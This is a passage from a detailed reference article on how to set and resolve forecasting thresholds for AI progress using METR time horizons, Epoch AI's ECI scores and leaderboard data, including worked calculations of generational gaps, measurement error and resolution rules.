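METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. The *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

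P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. As Lewis notes, this is essentially the ECI formula, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures task lengths directly, whereas Epoch AI has to estimate difficulty from the models' scores.

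The time horizon is a ratio scale because it is measured in minutes, which have a true zero. Repeating an earlier gap can therefore mean either adding the same number of minutes or multiplying by the same factor. People usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps represent equal factors, such as doublings.

The choice of scale can change a threshold more than tenfold. Ho and colleagues found a strong relation between their capability scores and METR's results (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Their formula for the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability score. It gives about 8 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 181 minutes for GPT-5. A threshold that repeats this gap above GPT-5 is about 6 hours if the same number of minutes is added, and about 67 hours if the horizon is multiplied by the same factor of 22 (both calculated for this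 reference from the formula, not from METR's measurements). Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 719 minutes (about 12 hours), would be past the lower threshold and far short of the higher one.

The formula also implies that one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, if the two anchors are used to convert the units (calculated for this reference). Epoch AI estimated about 5 points when it launched the index.

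### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

These scales measure correct answers, votes and task lengths, but people who set a gap as a threshold usually want to know about capability itself. In August 2026, Lewis argued on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that nobody has an interval scale for capability. He thinks equal gaps on a test could stand for equal gaps in capability only if the link between what the test measures and what people care about were almost exact.

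His most striking example uses METR's time horizon, which was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If an extra hour always represents the same gain in capability, this minor version update was a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any quantity that doubles every six months, because its growth over the last seven months exceeds all its earlier growth.

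This is a good argument against raw hours, but doublings don't lead to the same absurdity. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, and going from one minute to Opus 4.5's 293 minutes takes 8.2 (calculated for this reference). Lewis himself gives a reason to prefer doublings. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder relative to their ability, so the logarithm of time should be closer to ability than time itself.

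He also points out that a task's length depends on who is timed. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired when both did tasks from METR's own code. Timing faster people would divide all the lengths by roughly the same number. An eight-hour threshold would then be harder for a model to reach, but a gap of two doublings would stay two doublings. A gap in doublings is therefore a safer threshold than a fixed number of hours.

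Lewis objects that the ECI's intervals come from the curve that Epoch AI assumes. He compares the ECI with IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because psychologists fit the scores to a bell curve, not because anyone has found that they are equal amounts of intelligence. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling in place of the logistic curve, and it fitted the data about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). But the choice of curve can change which of two gaps is larger. Going from 50% to 75% on a benchmark is a larger step than going from 75% to 95% if the straight line is used, but a smaller one if the logistic curve is used.

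Lewis considers the choice between such curves a fairly minor problem, because it would hardly change the order of the models or the broad trend. He is more worried that the method uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, varying only its position and slope. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should behave alike. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the data would determine only the order of the models, and the ECI would be an ordinal scale.

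Lewis also worries that benchmark makers choose tasks that separate the models of the day, since that makes a benchmark useful to them. In his analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of the newer benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which were the strengths of the new reasoning models. He suspects that this change in the tests produced some of the faster progress that the ECI shows from 2024. METR's longer tasks may have had the same effect, in which case the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks.

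Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The ECI method estimates each benchmark's slope, so it may already have corrected for steeper benchmarks. But his doubts matter for a generational threshold, because two gaps several years apart will be measured on largely different benchmarks.

Human impressions don't settle the matter either. Ho and colleagues found that the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had the opposite impression. They suggested that the many releases in between made GPT-5 less surprising, and that they had too little data to estimate the oldest models well. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals never measured how impressive a model is.

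### Replies to the argument

One reader replied that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Another argued that the ECI and the time horizon measure the same thing in different units, so a straight line on one is an exponential curve on the other. Ho and colleagues' formula supports this, but it doesn't establish on which scale equal steps represent equal gains in capability.

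A third reader defended imperfect scales by pointing to temperature. Thermometers that rely on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers set them to agree. Scientists still arrived at a standard scale, and engineers keep checking whether their measurements predict the outcomes they need. Lewis had already considered this comparison in his essay, where he allows that AI research could be at a similar early stage but sees two differences. Rival thermometers disagree by small amounts, whereas measures of AI can follow curves of entirely different shapes. AI also has few equivalents of the freezing point of water, a fixed point that can be used to check a scale.

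Lizka, writing half a year earlier, was more willing to trust the scales of time horizons, because they estimate something in the real world, and of Elo ratings, because their units belong to the activity itself. But Lizka was sceptical about combining benchmarks into one index, because benchmarks tend to share the same biases. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may provide only as much evidence as three independent observations.

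For a threshold question, the most useful reply to Lewis is his own concession that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger even if they can't measure either. Hardly anyone doubts that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. A generational threshold needs only this kind of comparison, since the resolver has to know whether the new gap is at least as large as the old one. Most sensible scales will give the same answer if a model ends up far from the threshold, but if it ends up close, the answer may depend on the assumed curve, and Lewis is right that nobody can say which curve is correct.

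### Asking only about the index

A question writer can avoid the argument by asking about the index instead of capability itself. For example, traders in Manifold's market on the highest ECI score of 2026 only have to predict what Epoch AI will publish, so they don't need to agree on what a point means.

A question about a gap can work in the same way. For example, somebody could ask when Epoch AI will first report a model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the present anchors, the threshold is 170. Lewis's objection doesn't affect how this question resolves, because the resolver only has to subtract published numbers, but it does apply if somebody concludes that the two gaps represent equal amounts of progress.

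A forecast about the ECI is also a rough forecast about many benchmarks, including some that nobody has run on the new model yet, because Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into expected benchmark scores. On ARC-AGI, for example, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% when the ECI score rises from 140 to 150.

However, the forecaster also has to predict how Epoch AI will change its set of benchmarks. If it adds several hard programming benchmarks, models that are good at programming will probably gain points without having improved. Even a change that adds no tasks can affect scores. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves has about the same effect as counting it twice.

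Lizka advises tracking milestones directly, which may be better for someone who wants to know what models can do. For example, forecasters could predict when a model will first complete a particular task. This requires no interval scale, but it doesn't measure how much better the new model is.

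## Setting the threshold as an earlier generational gap

People who remember the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 often use it as a unit. They predict, for example, that some future model will beat today's best by as much as GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. If A and B are the scores of two existing models, the rule "as far above B as B was above A" gives

threshold = B + (B − A)

GPT-4 scores 126.19 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.00, a gap of 23.81 points. A later model would have to score 173.81 to repeat that gap over GPT-5. A forecaster can also add an older gap, such as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to GPT-5's score.

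For time horizons, which grow by doubling, the rule needs a ratio in place of a difference:

threshold = B × (B / A)

According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, METR put GPT-4's time horizon at five minutes and GPT-5's at two hours and 17 minutes, about 27 times as long. Multiplying GPT-5's horizon by 27 again gives roughly 63 hours, close to the 67 hours from Ho and colleagues' formula (calculated for this reference). The two formulas are the same rule, because taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference.

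### Two forecasts of a GPT-4-sized jump

HunterJay, who works in field robotics, posted *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* on the discussion site LessWrong in October 2023. For 2024, he predicted "GPT-5 or equivalent", a jump from GPT-4 as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For 2026, he predicted GPT-6 or equivalent, another jump of the same size. He gave each individual prediction a 40% to 70% chance of being right.

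His 2024 prediction included the words "or equivalent", so he could score it even though OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year. In January 2025 he compared the best models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several benchmarks and rated the predicted jump "Mostly True". The ECI supports that rating. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 112.95, 13.24 points below GPT-4. Adding 13.24 to GPT-4's score gives a threshold of 139.43, and the first model to pass it was o1, with 142.67, in December 2024 (calculated for this reference).

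He had called it possible but unlikely that a GPT-6 equivalent would arrive in 2025. A year later he leaned towards thinking it had not, though he found it "surprisingly debatable" whether the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4, from GPT-4 to o1, and from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 were about the same size. On the ECI, the step from GPT-4 to o1 is 16.5 points and the step from o1 to Opus 4.5 is 7.3.

But Opus 4.5 wasn't the highest-scoring model of 2025, and the answer also depends on where the second jump starts. If it starts at 139.43, the score that a GPT-5 equivalent needed, then a GPT-6 equivalent needs 152.67, which Gemini 3 Pro passed in November 2025. If it starts at the score of o1, the model that reached the first threshold, then the second threshold is about three points higher, because o1 overshot the first by that much. No model reached that higher threshold of 155.91 in 2025, when the best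 score was 155.07 (all calculated for this reference).

HunterJay once wrote GPT-3 where he had earlier written GPT-3.5, and corrected it after a reader noticed. The slip would have made the gap much larger. On METR's estimates, as Obsolete gives them, GPT-3 had a time horizon of nine seconds, GPT-3.5 had one of 36 seconds, and GPT-4 had one of five minutes. GPT-4 was therefore a 33-fold gain on GPT-3 but only an eightfold gain on GPT-3.5. HunterJay's reviews so far stop at the end of 2025, so he has not scored the 2026 prediction.

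In early 2025, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI made a similar forecast based on training compute. GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation to train as earlier models, and almost every leading model since had used a similar amount or less. The essay predicted that the next generation would use more than ten times as much as GPT-4, and would therefore bring a jump "at least as big as the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4".

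Its author checked the size of the jump by converting computation into time. If better methods double training efficiency every five months, a tenfold increase in computation, which is a little more than three doublings, equals about 17 months of better methods. Adding the ten months left until the end of 2025 gave 27 months of progress, more than the industry had seen in the two years since GPT-4.

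xAI's Grok 3, the first model of the new generation, used roughly ten times the computation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but beat it by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5. The author thought this was because xAI's methods lagged behind those of its rivals, so the fair comparison was with xAI's own Grok 2. He expected OpenAI's next model to improve on GPT-4o by about as much as Grok 3 had improved on Grok 2.

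That more modest prediction did well. On the ECI, Grok 3 is 8.3 points above Grok 2, and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is 8.3 points above the last version of GPT-4o, though neither gain reaches 13.2. The larger forecast is harder to score because the essay never named a baseline for it. If the baseline is the last version of GPT-4o, GPT-5 comfortably made the jump with a gain of 20.6 points. If the baseline is o1, the best released model at the time, the forecast required a score of 155.9 by the end of 2025 and missed by less than a point (all calculated for this reference).

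### Ratios of average scores

The rule also needs a number for the earlier gap, and some ways of calculating one produce meaningless results. In the Manifold market *What will the aggregate improvement of GPT5 be over GPT4*, the creator would ask knowledgeable people for the five most credible benchmarks with scores for both models, then average the percentage changes. The answer couldn't exceed 300, and traders at one point expected 157.

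The worked example under the question used a different method. In it, GPT-4 averages 50 points over five benchmarks and GPT-5 averages 75, so the market resolves to 75 / 50 × 100 = 150. Suppose GPT-4's five scores are 90, 80, 50, 25 and 5, and GPT-5's are 95, 90, 80, 70 and 40. These scores have the same averages as the example, but the average percentage increase is 192% (calculated for this reference), mostly because one score rose from 5 to 40, a 700% increase.

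This could easily have happened with real scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Obsolete gives 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65% for GPT-5, which is below the 74.9% that Krietzberg reported at launch. Even a score of 65% is an increase of more than 2,200%. If the creator had picked SWE-bench as one of the five benchmarks, the market would have hit its cap of 300 even if GPT-5 had made no progress on the other four (calculated for this reference).

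A reader complained that an "improvement" from 80 to 120 should count as 50%, not 150%. Traders therefore had to guess which formula would be used as well as the score.

The ratio of averages avoids the problem with very low scores, but it makes a poor unit for a threshold. In the example, GPT-5's successor would need to score 75 × 1.5 = 112.5 points out of 100. The ratio also depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. Going from 50% to 75% right multiplies the right answers by 1.5 but halves the wrong ones, which one could equally call a twofold improvement.

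### The MMLU example

A difference in percentage points can run into the same ceiling, as it did on OTIS Mock AIME. When GPT-5 came out, Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that on many benchmarks it had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked him which benchmarks he meant, he named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

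The scores were right, but even a perfect model would have looked like a slowdown on both MMLU and HumanEval. To repeat GPT-4's gains, GPT-5 would have needed to score 128% on MMLU, where GPT-4 had gained 42 points, and 134% on HumanEval (both calculated for this reference).

Converting the percentages to log-odds, as the ECI does, helps only a little. On MMLU, the threshold becomes 98%, which is still out of reach if the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions. On HumanEval, the conversion fails because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is infinite.

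So the rule needs a scale wide enough to separate three models, the two that define the gap and a later one that has to improve by the same amount. Single benchmarks rarely have that range. Epoch AI found this problem when it compared the two generations in 2025. By the time of GPT-5, scores were near the maximum on most benchmarks where GPT-3 had a meaningful score. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval.

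Epoch AI instead used different benchmarks for the two steps. For each step, it chose tests that people cited widely at the time and that the older model did poorly on, and it found dramatic gains in both cases. This is decent evidence that GPT-5 was a big improvement on GPT-4, contrary to those who called it a disappointment. But it can't show which step was bigger, because a test that the older model fails always leaves room for a large gain.

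### A smaller gap in less time

The time horizon can be used to compare all three models. Using METR's estimates, Epoch AI found that it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Taken alone, these figures suggest that progress slowed. Obsolete, whose rounded numbers give factors of 33 and 27, also said they suggested a relative slowdown, but added that GPT-5 came sooner after GPT-4 than GPT-4 had after GPT-3.

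The table shows how much difference the wait makes. It gives the days between the releases divided by the number of doublings, which is 5.2 for a 36-fold gain and 4.6 for a 25-fold gain (calculated for this reference).

| Step | Gain in time horizon | Doublings | Days between releases | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 5.17 | 1,020 | 197 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 4.64 | 877 | 189 |

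The horizon doubled about every 190 to 200 days in both periods, if anything slightly faster in the later one. GPT-5's gain was smaller because OpenAI released it 143 days sooner.

The ECI gives a starker example. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points above GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points above GPT-5, based on the score of 167 that Epoch AI published for Astra later in September 2026. The first gain took 877 days and the second took 392, so the rate of progress rose from 9.9 to 15.8 points a year (calculated for this reference). A resolver who only checks whether Astra repeated the earlier gap would record a failure even though progress was more than 50% faster.

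Part of the reason is that GPT-4's successor took so long that the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 covers both a slow period and a fast one. The trend of 14 points a year began with the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI puts the rise for models without reasoning at only 6 points a year.

The objection to using this gap as a threshold is that its size depends on when OpenAI decided to call a model "GPT-5". According to a rumour that Wildeford repeated, OpenAI considered giving that name to o1, GPT-4.5 or o3. If it had chosen GPT-4.5, a model one generation later would need to score only 149.1, which is less than the real GPT-5 scored. If it had chosen o1 or o3, the threshold would be 159.2 or 167.9 (calculated for this reference). These thresholds are further apart than the candidates' scores because the formula is equivalent to 2B − A, so each extra point on B's score raises the threshold by two.

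A question about the gap can still be resolved, but a forecaster who wants to predict the speed of progress should state a number of points per year, or at least set a deadline for the gap.

### Thresholds for a model one generation above GPT-5

Someone asking in September 2026 whether AI had advanced by a generation since GPT-5 could have set any of several thresholds using the ECI. The table uses Epoch AI's scores, and the thresholds were calculated for this reference.

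| Starting point | Gap to add | Threshold | Did GPT-6 Astra reach it with 167? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2) | twice GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (2 × 13.2) | 152.7 | yes |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (13.2) | 163.2 | yes |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (23.8) | 173.8 | no |

The threshold of 152.7 comes from HunterJay's chain of equal jumps. It is easy to reach because the real GPT-5 was almost twice as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-3.5, and so had already covered most of the second jump.

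The other two thresholds both start from GPT-5, and Astra falls between them. It made 128% of the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 71% of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. When Greg Brockman called it a "generational leap", he was right by the smaller unit and wrong by the larger one. (Claude Fable 5.1, at 164 on Lee's early figures, had also cleared 163.2, so the leap wasn't OpenAI's alone.)

For a question about GPT-6, the obvious unit is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, since both steps run from one whole-number version to the next. The newsletter Obsolete makes a case for the smaller step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Early ChatGPT users went straight from one to the other and were astonished, so many people have this jump in mind when they speak of a new generation. Obsolete also gives a reason not to expect the same astonishment again. The GPT-3.5 models and their immediate predecessors could follow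 plain instructions, which the original GPT-3 could barely do, and this opened up new uses. A later model can gain as many points without opening up anything comparable.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Bogaart and colleagues' figures, just above the threshold of 173.8. But that score comes from a later edition of the index than the September table used to set the threshold. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so the threshold is 300 minus GPT-4's score. If the later edition put GPT-4 half a point lower, Fable 5.2 would need 174.3.

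The candidates can also come from developers other than OpenAI, unless the question restricts them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as the top two on the ECI. She tested them and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Knowing when a model will reach the threshold therefore doesn't tell a forecaster when AI can replace office staff.

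### Which GPT-4, and which GPT-3.5?

All the thresholds so far use the GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI released an updated version in June 2023, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 121.92, 4.3 points lower. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the update may not have been worse, but a resolver who looks up "GPT-4" has to choose which version's score to use.

Using the June version of GPT-4 shrinks the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 13.2 to 9.0 and widens the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 23.8 to 28.1, because GPT-4 is the end of the first gap and the start of the second. A threshold set above GPT-5 by the first gap therefore falls from 163.2 to 159.0, while one set by the second gap rises from 173.8 to 178.1 (calculated for this reference).

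The effect is strongest when GPT-4 itself is the baseline, because its score then counts twice, once as the starting point and once in the gap added to it. With the June GPT-4, a model needs 130.9 points instead of 139.4 to be as far above GPT-4 as GPT-4 was above GPT-3.5. OpenAI's small o1-mini reached this lower threshold in September 2024, three months before o1.

Epoch AI's table lists three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which score 112.95 (June 2023), 118.21 (November 2023) and 114.33 (January 2024). The next table combines the oldest and the strongest of these with both versions of GPT-4 (calculated for this reference).

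| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Gap | Threshold above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | March 2023 | 13.2 | 163.2 |
| June 2023 | June 2023 | 9.0 | 159.0 |
| November 2023 | March 2023 | 8.0 | 158.0 |
| November 2023 | June 2023 | 3.7 | 153.7 |

Four resolvers who all apply the criterion "as big a jump as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4" can set thresholds almost ten points apart. At the trend of 14 points a year, that is more than eight months of progress.

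This table doesn't include the GPT-3.5 that people used before GPT-4, because Epoch AI left out models from before 2023. Even the oldest GPT-3.5 Turbo listed, from June 2023, came out three months after GPT-4. If OpenAI had improved the model between the two versions, the true gap was larger than 13.2 and the threshold above GPT-5 should be higher than 163.2. The June 2023 version is the best available substitute because it is the earliest, but a question that relies on it should name it.

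Substitutes of this kind are common. When Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 on individual benchmarks, it couldn't get scores for the March 2023 model on three of them. It used the June version for GPQA Diamond and a set of hard mathematics problems, and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo for practice papers from a mathematics competition. Epoch called the results a loose lower bound on GPT-5's gain, but that assumes the later versions were at least as good as the original. GPT-4 Turbo was better by 1.4 points on the September 2026 table, but the June GPT-4 was worse, so the comparison may have exaggerated the gain on the two benchmarks that used it.

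A question writer can avoid most of this by naming "GPT-4 (March 2023)" and stating its score as of the day the question opens. Anyone who later finds a different number can then tell whether the resolver used another model or Epoch AI revised the score.

### A lead over rivals

Obsolete attributed much of the disappointment with GPT-5 to the wrong comparison. Critics compared it with rival models from the previous few months, which it beat only narrowly, rather than with GPT-4. Some forecast questions build the comparison with rivals into their resolution rules. The forecasting company FutureSearch asks when OpenAI will release a "step change", defined as a model that leads on more than half of the major benchmarks at once for at least four weeks.

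Such a rule has an advantage over a gap because the resolver only needs to know which model scored highest on each benchmark. An ordinal scale is therefore enough, and Lewis's objection doesn't arise. Saturation is also less of a problem, at least until several models tie at the top.

A rule based on gains over earlier models and a rule based on leads over competitors can disagree about the same model. On its own index of benchmarks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points, six more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was a clear advance under the first rule but would not count under the second, because it only tied with Anthropic's model.

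Conversely, a modest improvement can hold a lead for months if rivals have nothing ready. GPT-5 raised the ECI record by 2.5 points, yet no other company's model overtook it on the index until Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days later (calculated for this reference).

FutureSearch judges that Astra doesn't qualify as a step change and that the next models may not either. It gives a 10% chance of a qualifying release by 15 January 2027 and 25% by 15 June 2027, with a median date of 31 March 2028 and at least a 10% chance that it never happens. This is more because of competition than slow progress. Rivals release new models every two to six weeks, and each needs to win back only a few benchmarks to end OpenAI's majority. Anthropic is also ahead in programming and OpenAI in mathematics, so even the best model overall might not lead on most tests.

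The forecast date therefore depends as much on competition as on capability. If every company doubled its rate of progress, models would reach the thresholds of 163.2 and 173.8 sooner, but a four-week lead might become harder to keep.

Deciding which model leads is also hard. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model took over. FutureSearch's question also has no fixed list of major benchmarks, and OpenAI announced the ones on which its model did well. Even if the resolver accepts them all, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, can't count as a step change before 15 December.

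## Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed

Between April and July 2026, four models came within about two points of the ECI threshold. The threshold is 163.24, the score that would put a model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-4 was above GPT-3.5. The published scores were 162.48 for Claude Fable 5, 161.71 for GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.59 for Claude Opus 5 and 161.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so by these scores none crossed it.

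Close calls like these are normal when the frontier moves in steps of one to three points, because the errors in the scores are about as large as the steps. The resolver needs a rule for them, and another for tests that change while the question is open, as most of the major tests did in 2026.

### Claude Fable 5's near miss

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each score, and Claude Fable 5's runs from 159.33 to 165.76. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard errors of the middle. The standard error is the typical size of an error, and here it is

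(165.76 − 159.33) / (2 × 1.645) = 1.95 points

The threshold is 0.76 points, or 0.39 standard errors, above Fable 5's score. About 35% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.39 standard errors above the mean, so there was about a 35% chance that the model's true score was above the threshold (calculated for this reference). The true score is the one Epoch AI would get with unlimited results from benchmarks like those in the index.

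The same calculation gives 20% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 17% for Claude Opus 5 and 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the four models was therefore more likely to be below the threshold than above it. But if their errors were independent, the chance that all four were below it was only 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.90, or 39%, which leaves a 61% chance that at least one had crossed (calculated for this reference). The errors probably aren't independent, because Epoch AI tests the models on many of the same benchmarks, so the chance that at least one had crossed was between 35% and 61%.

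### The threshold has an error too

So far the threshold has been an exact number, but it comes from two other estimates:

threshold = 150 + GPT-4 − GPT-3.5

GPT-5's score of 150 has no interval because Epoch AI fixes it by convention. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.78 to 130.06, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo has one from 105.08 to 117.63. Their standard errors are 2.8 and 3.8 points, both larger than Fable 5's. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 4.7 points. This gives the threshold a 90% interval from 155.4 to 171.0 (calculated for this reference).

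Including this error raises Fable 5's chance of having crossed the threshold from 35% to 44%. If GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167, has the same standard error as Fable 5, its chance falls from 97% to 77% (calculated for this reference). An uncertain threshold pulls every probability towards 50%, so even a model that scores well above the estimated threshold may not have repeated the old gap.

These figures are rough. The published intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo extend further below the estimates than above them, so the errors aren't quite normal. The two models were also scored on many of the same benchmarks, and any error they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold's interval would narrow to between 157.6 and 168.9.

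Epoch AI has what it needs to do this properly. It used 500 bootstrap samples, which are versions of the index calculated from randomly redrawn data, to draw the uncertainty bands around its trend lines. Someone with those samples could calculate the threshold and Fable 5's score in each one, then count how often the score exceeds the threshold. This would account for errors that affect both the score and the threshold.

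The higher threshold, which repeats the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5, is more certain because it depends only on GPT-4's score. It equals 300 minus that score, which gives a central value of 173.8 and a 90% interval of 169.9 to 179.2 (calculated for this reference). Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is well inside that interval.

A question writer can prevent arguments about the threshold at resolution by writing "163.24" into the question instead of the formula. Forecasters then have to deal with one uncertain number instead of three. Fixing the threshold doesn't make it a better measure of the old gap.

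### Many attempts at one threshold

The simplest rule is to resolve the question at the first published score above the threshold. This works well for a single model, but it tends to resolve the question as yes too early when many models are tested.

Suppose each model is truly below the threshold and has a probability p of scoring above it by luck. It avoids a false yes with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all k models avoid one with probability (1 − p)^k, so

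P(at least one false yes) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model whose true score is two points below the threshold, measured with a standard error of two points, has a 16% chance of a false yes. The chance of at least one false yes is 50% with four such models and 82% with ten (calculated for this reference). The figures for four and ten models are the worst case, because they assume independent errors. If every model had exactly the same error, for example because a faulty benchmark raised all their scores equally, the chance would stay at 16% however many models were tested.

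A score that is too low by chance doesn't offset one that is too high, because the high score ends the question, while the low one only leaves it open until the next model arrives a few weeks later. Under a rule about the first score "ever reported", each revision to the index also gives every existing model another chance to cross the threshold. Astra's score, for example, rose from 166 to 167 and then 169 as Epoch AI updated its figures.

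On Arena, developers could choose how many attempts to make. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site, then called Chatbot Arena, let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If each variant independently had a 5% chance of a lucky score, the chance of at least one lucky score among 27 would be 75% (calculated for this reference).

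To see how much luck could affect scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The published margins were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average (calculated for this reference). That is about the same as the gap between Polymarket's two thresholds for OpenAI's next model, 1450 and 1470.

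The paper's estimate for variants that differ in quality is less clear. Its main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box reports about 100 points from only ten. Some of that gain would be real, since a company that picks the best of several different variants often gets a better model. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, as they acknowledge, but their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

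Counting only votes cast after the public release would fix most of the problem, because the luck that helped a variant win the private contest wouldn't carry over. The resolution rule should also require the leaderboard entry to be the version the public can use, because Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it was.

### Three rules for a close call

A question can resolve on the published score (the point estimate), or it can require the lower end of the interval to be above the threshold. It can also require confirmation, either from a second model or from the same model at a later date.

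The table applies these rules to four thresholds on the ECI. The first three come from HunterJay's chain of equal jumps, and the fourth, 160, is the round number from the forecast about "the next generation". The dates are this reference's reading of Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, so they don't reflect the scores Epoch AI had published when each model was released.

| Threshold | Point estimate | Lower end of the 90% interval | Second model |
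|---|---|---|---|
| 139.4 | o1, 17 December 2024 | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 |
| 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 |
| 155.9 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | none by mid-August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |

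For each of the first three thresholds, all the rules gave crossing dates within five weeks of each other. At 160, the rules gave different results. GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 all scored above 161, but the lower ends of their intervals were all below 160. A forecast of "by the end of June" would have been correct under two rules and incorrect under the third.

The lower-end rule protects strongly against a false yes, but it does so by raising the threshold. A model with Fable 5's interval has to score about three points above the stated number. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly three months to gain that much (calculated for this reference). The rule also favors heavily tested models. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is three points wide, while its interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 17 points wide and starts at 140.5. Qwen3-Max, with a score of 143.8,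 would fail a threshold of 141 only because there is little evidence about it.

Waiting for a second model works better when releases are frequent. In the example with four models two points below the threshold, the chance of a false yes falls from 50% to 12%, because two of them would have to reach the threshold by chance (calculated for this reference, again assuming independent errors). In the table, the wait was never longer than seven weeks. The rule should specify whether the question resolves to the date of the first crossing or of the confirmation, since a deadline can fall between the two.

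Confirming the result at a later date works best on Arena, where new votes keep coming in. The Manifold market *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5?* required the Claude model to stay ahead for the whole first month after both were listed, so that a temporary lead "due to noise" wouldn't count. Later confirmation adds less on the ECI, because most of the benchmark results behind a score stay the same from month to month.

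The point estimate is good enough for a question about a single named model, although none of these rules is the correct one. Forecasters can allow for the estimate's errors if they know in advance that the resolver will use it.

### New tasks in METR's time horizons

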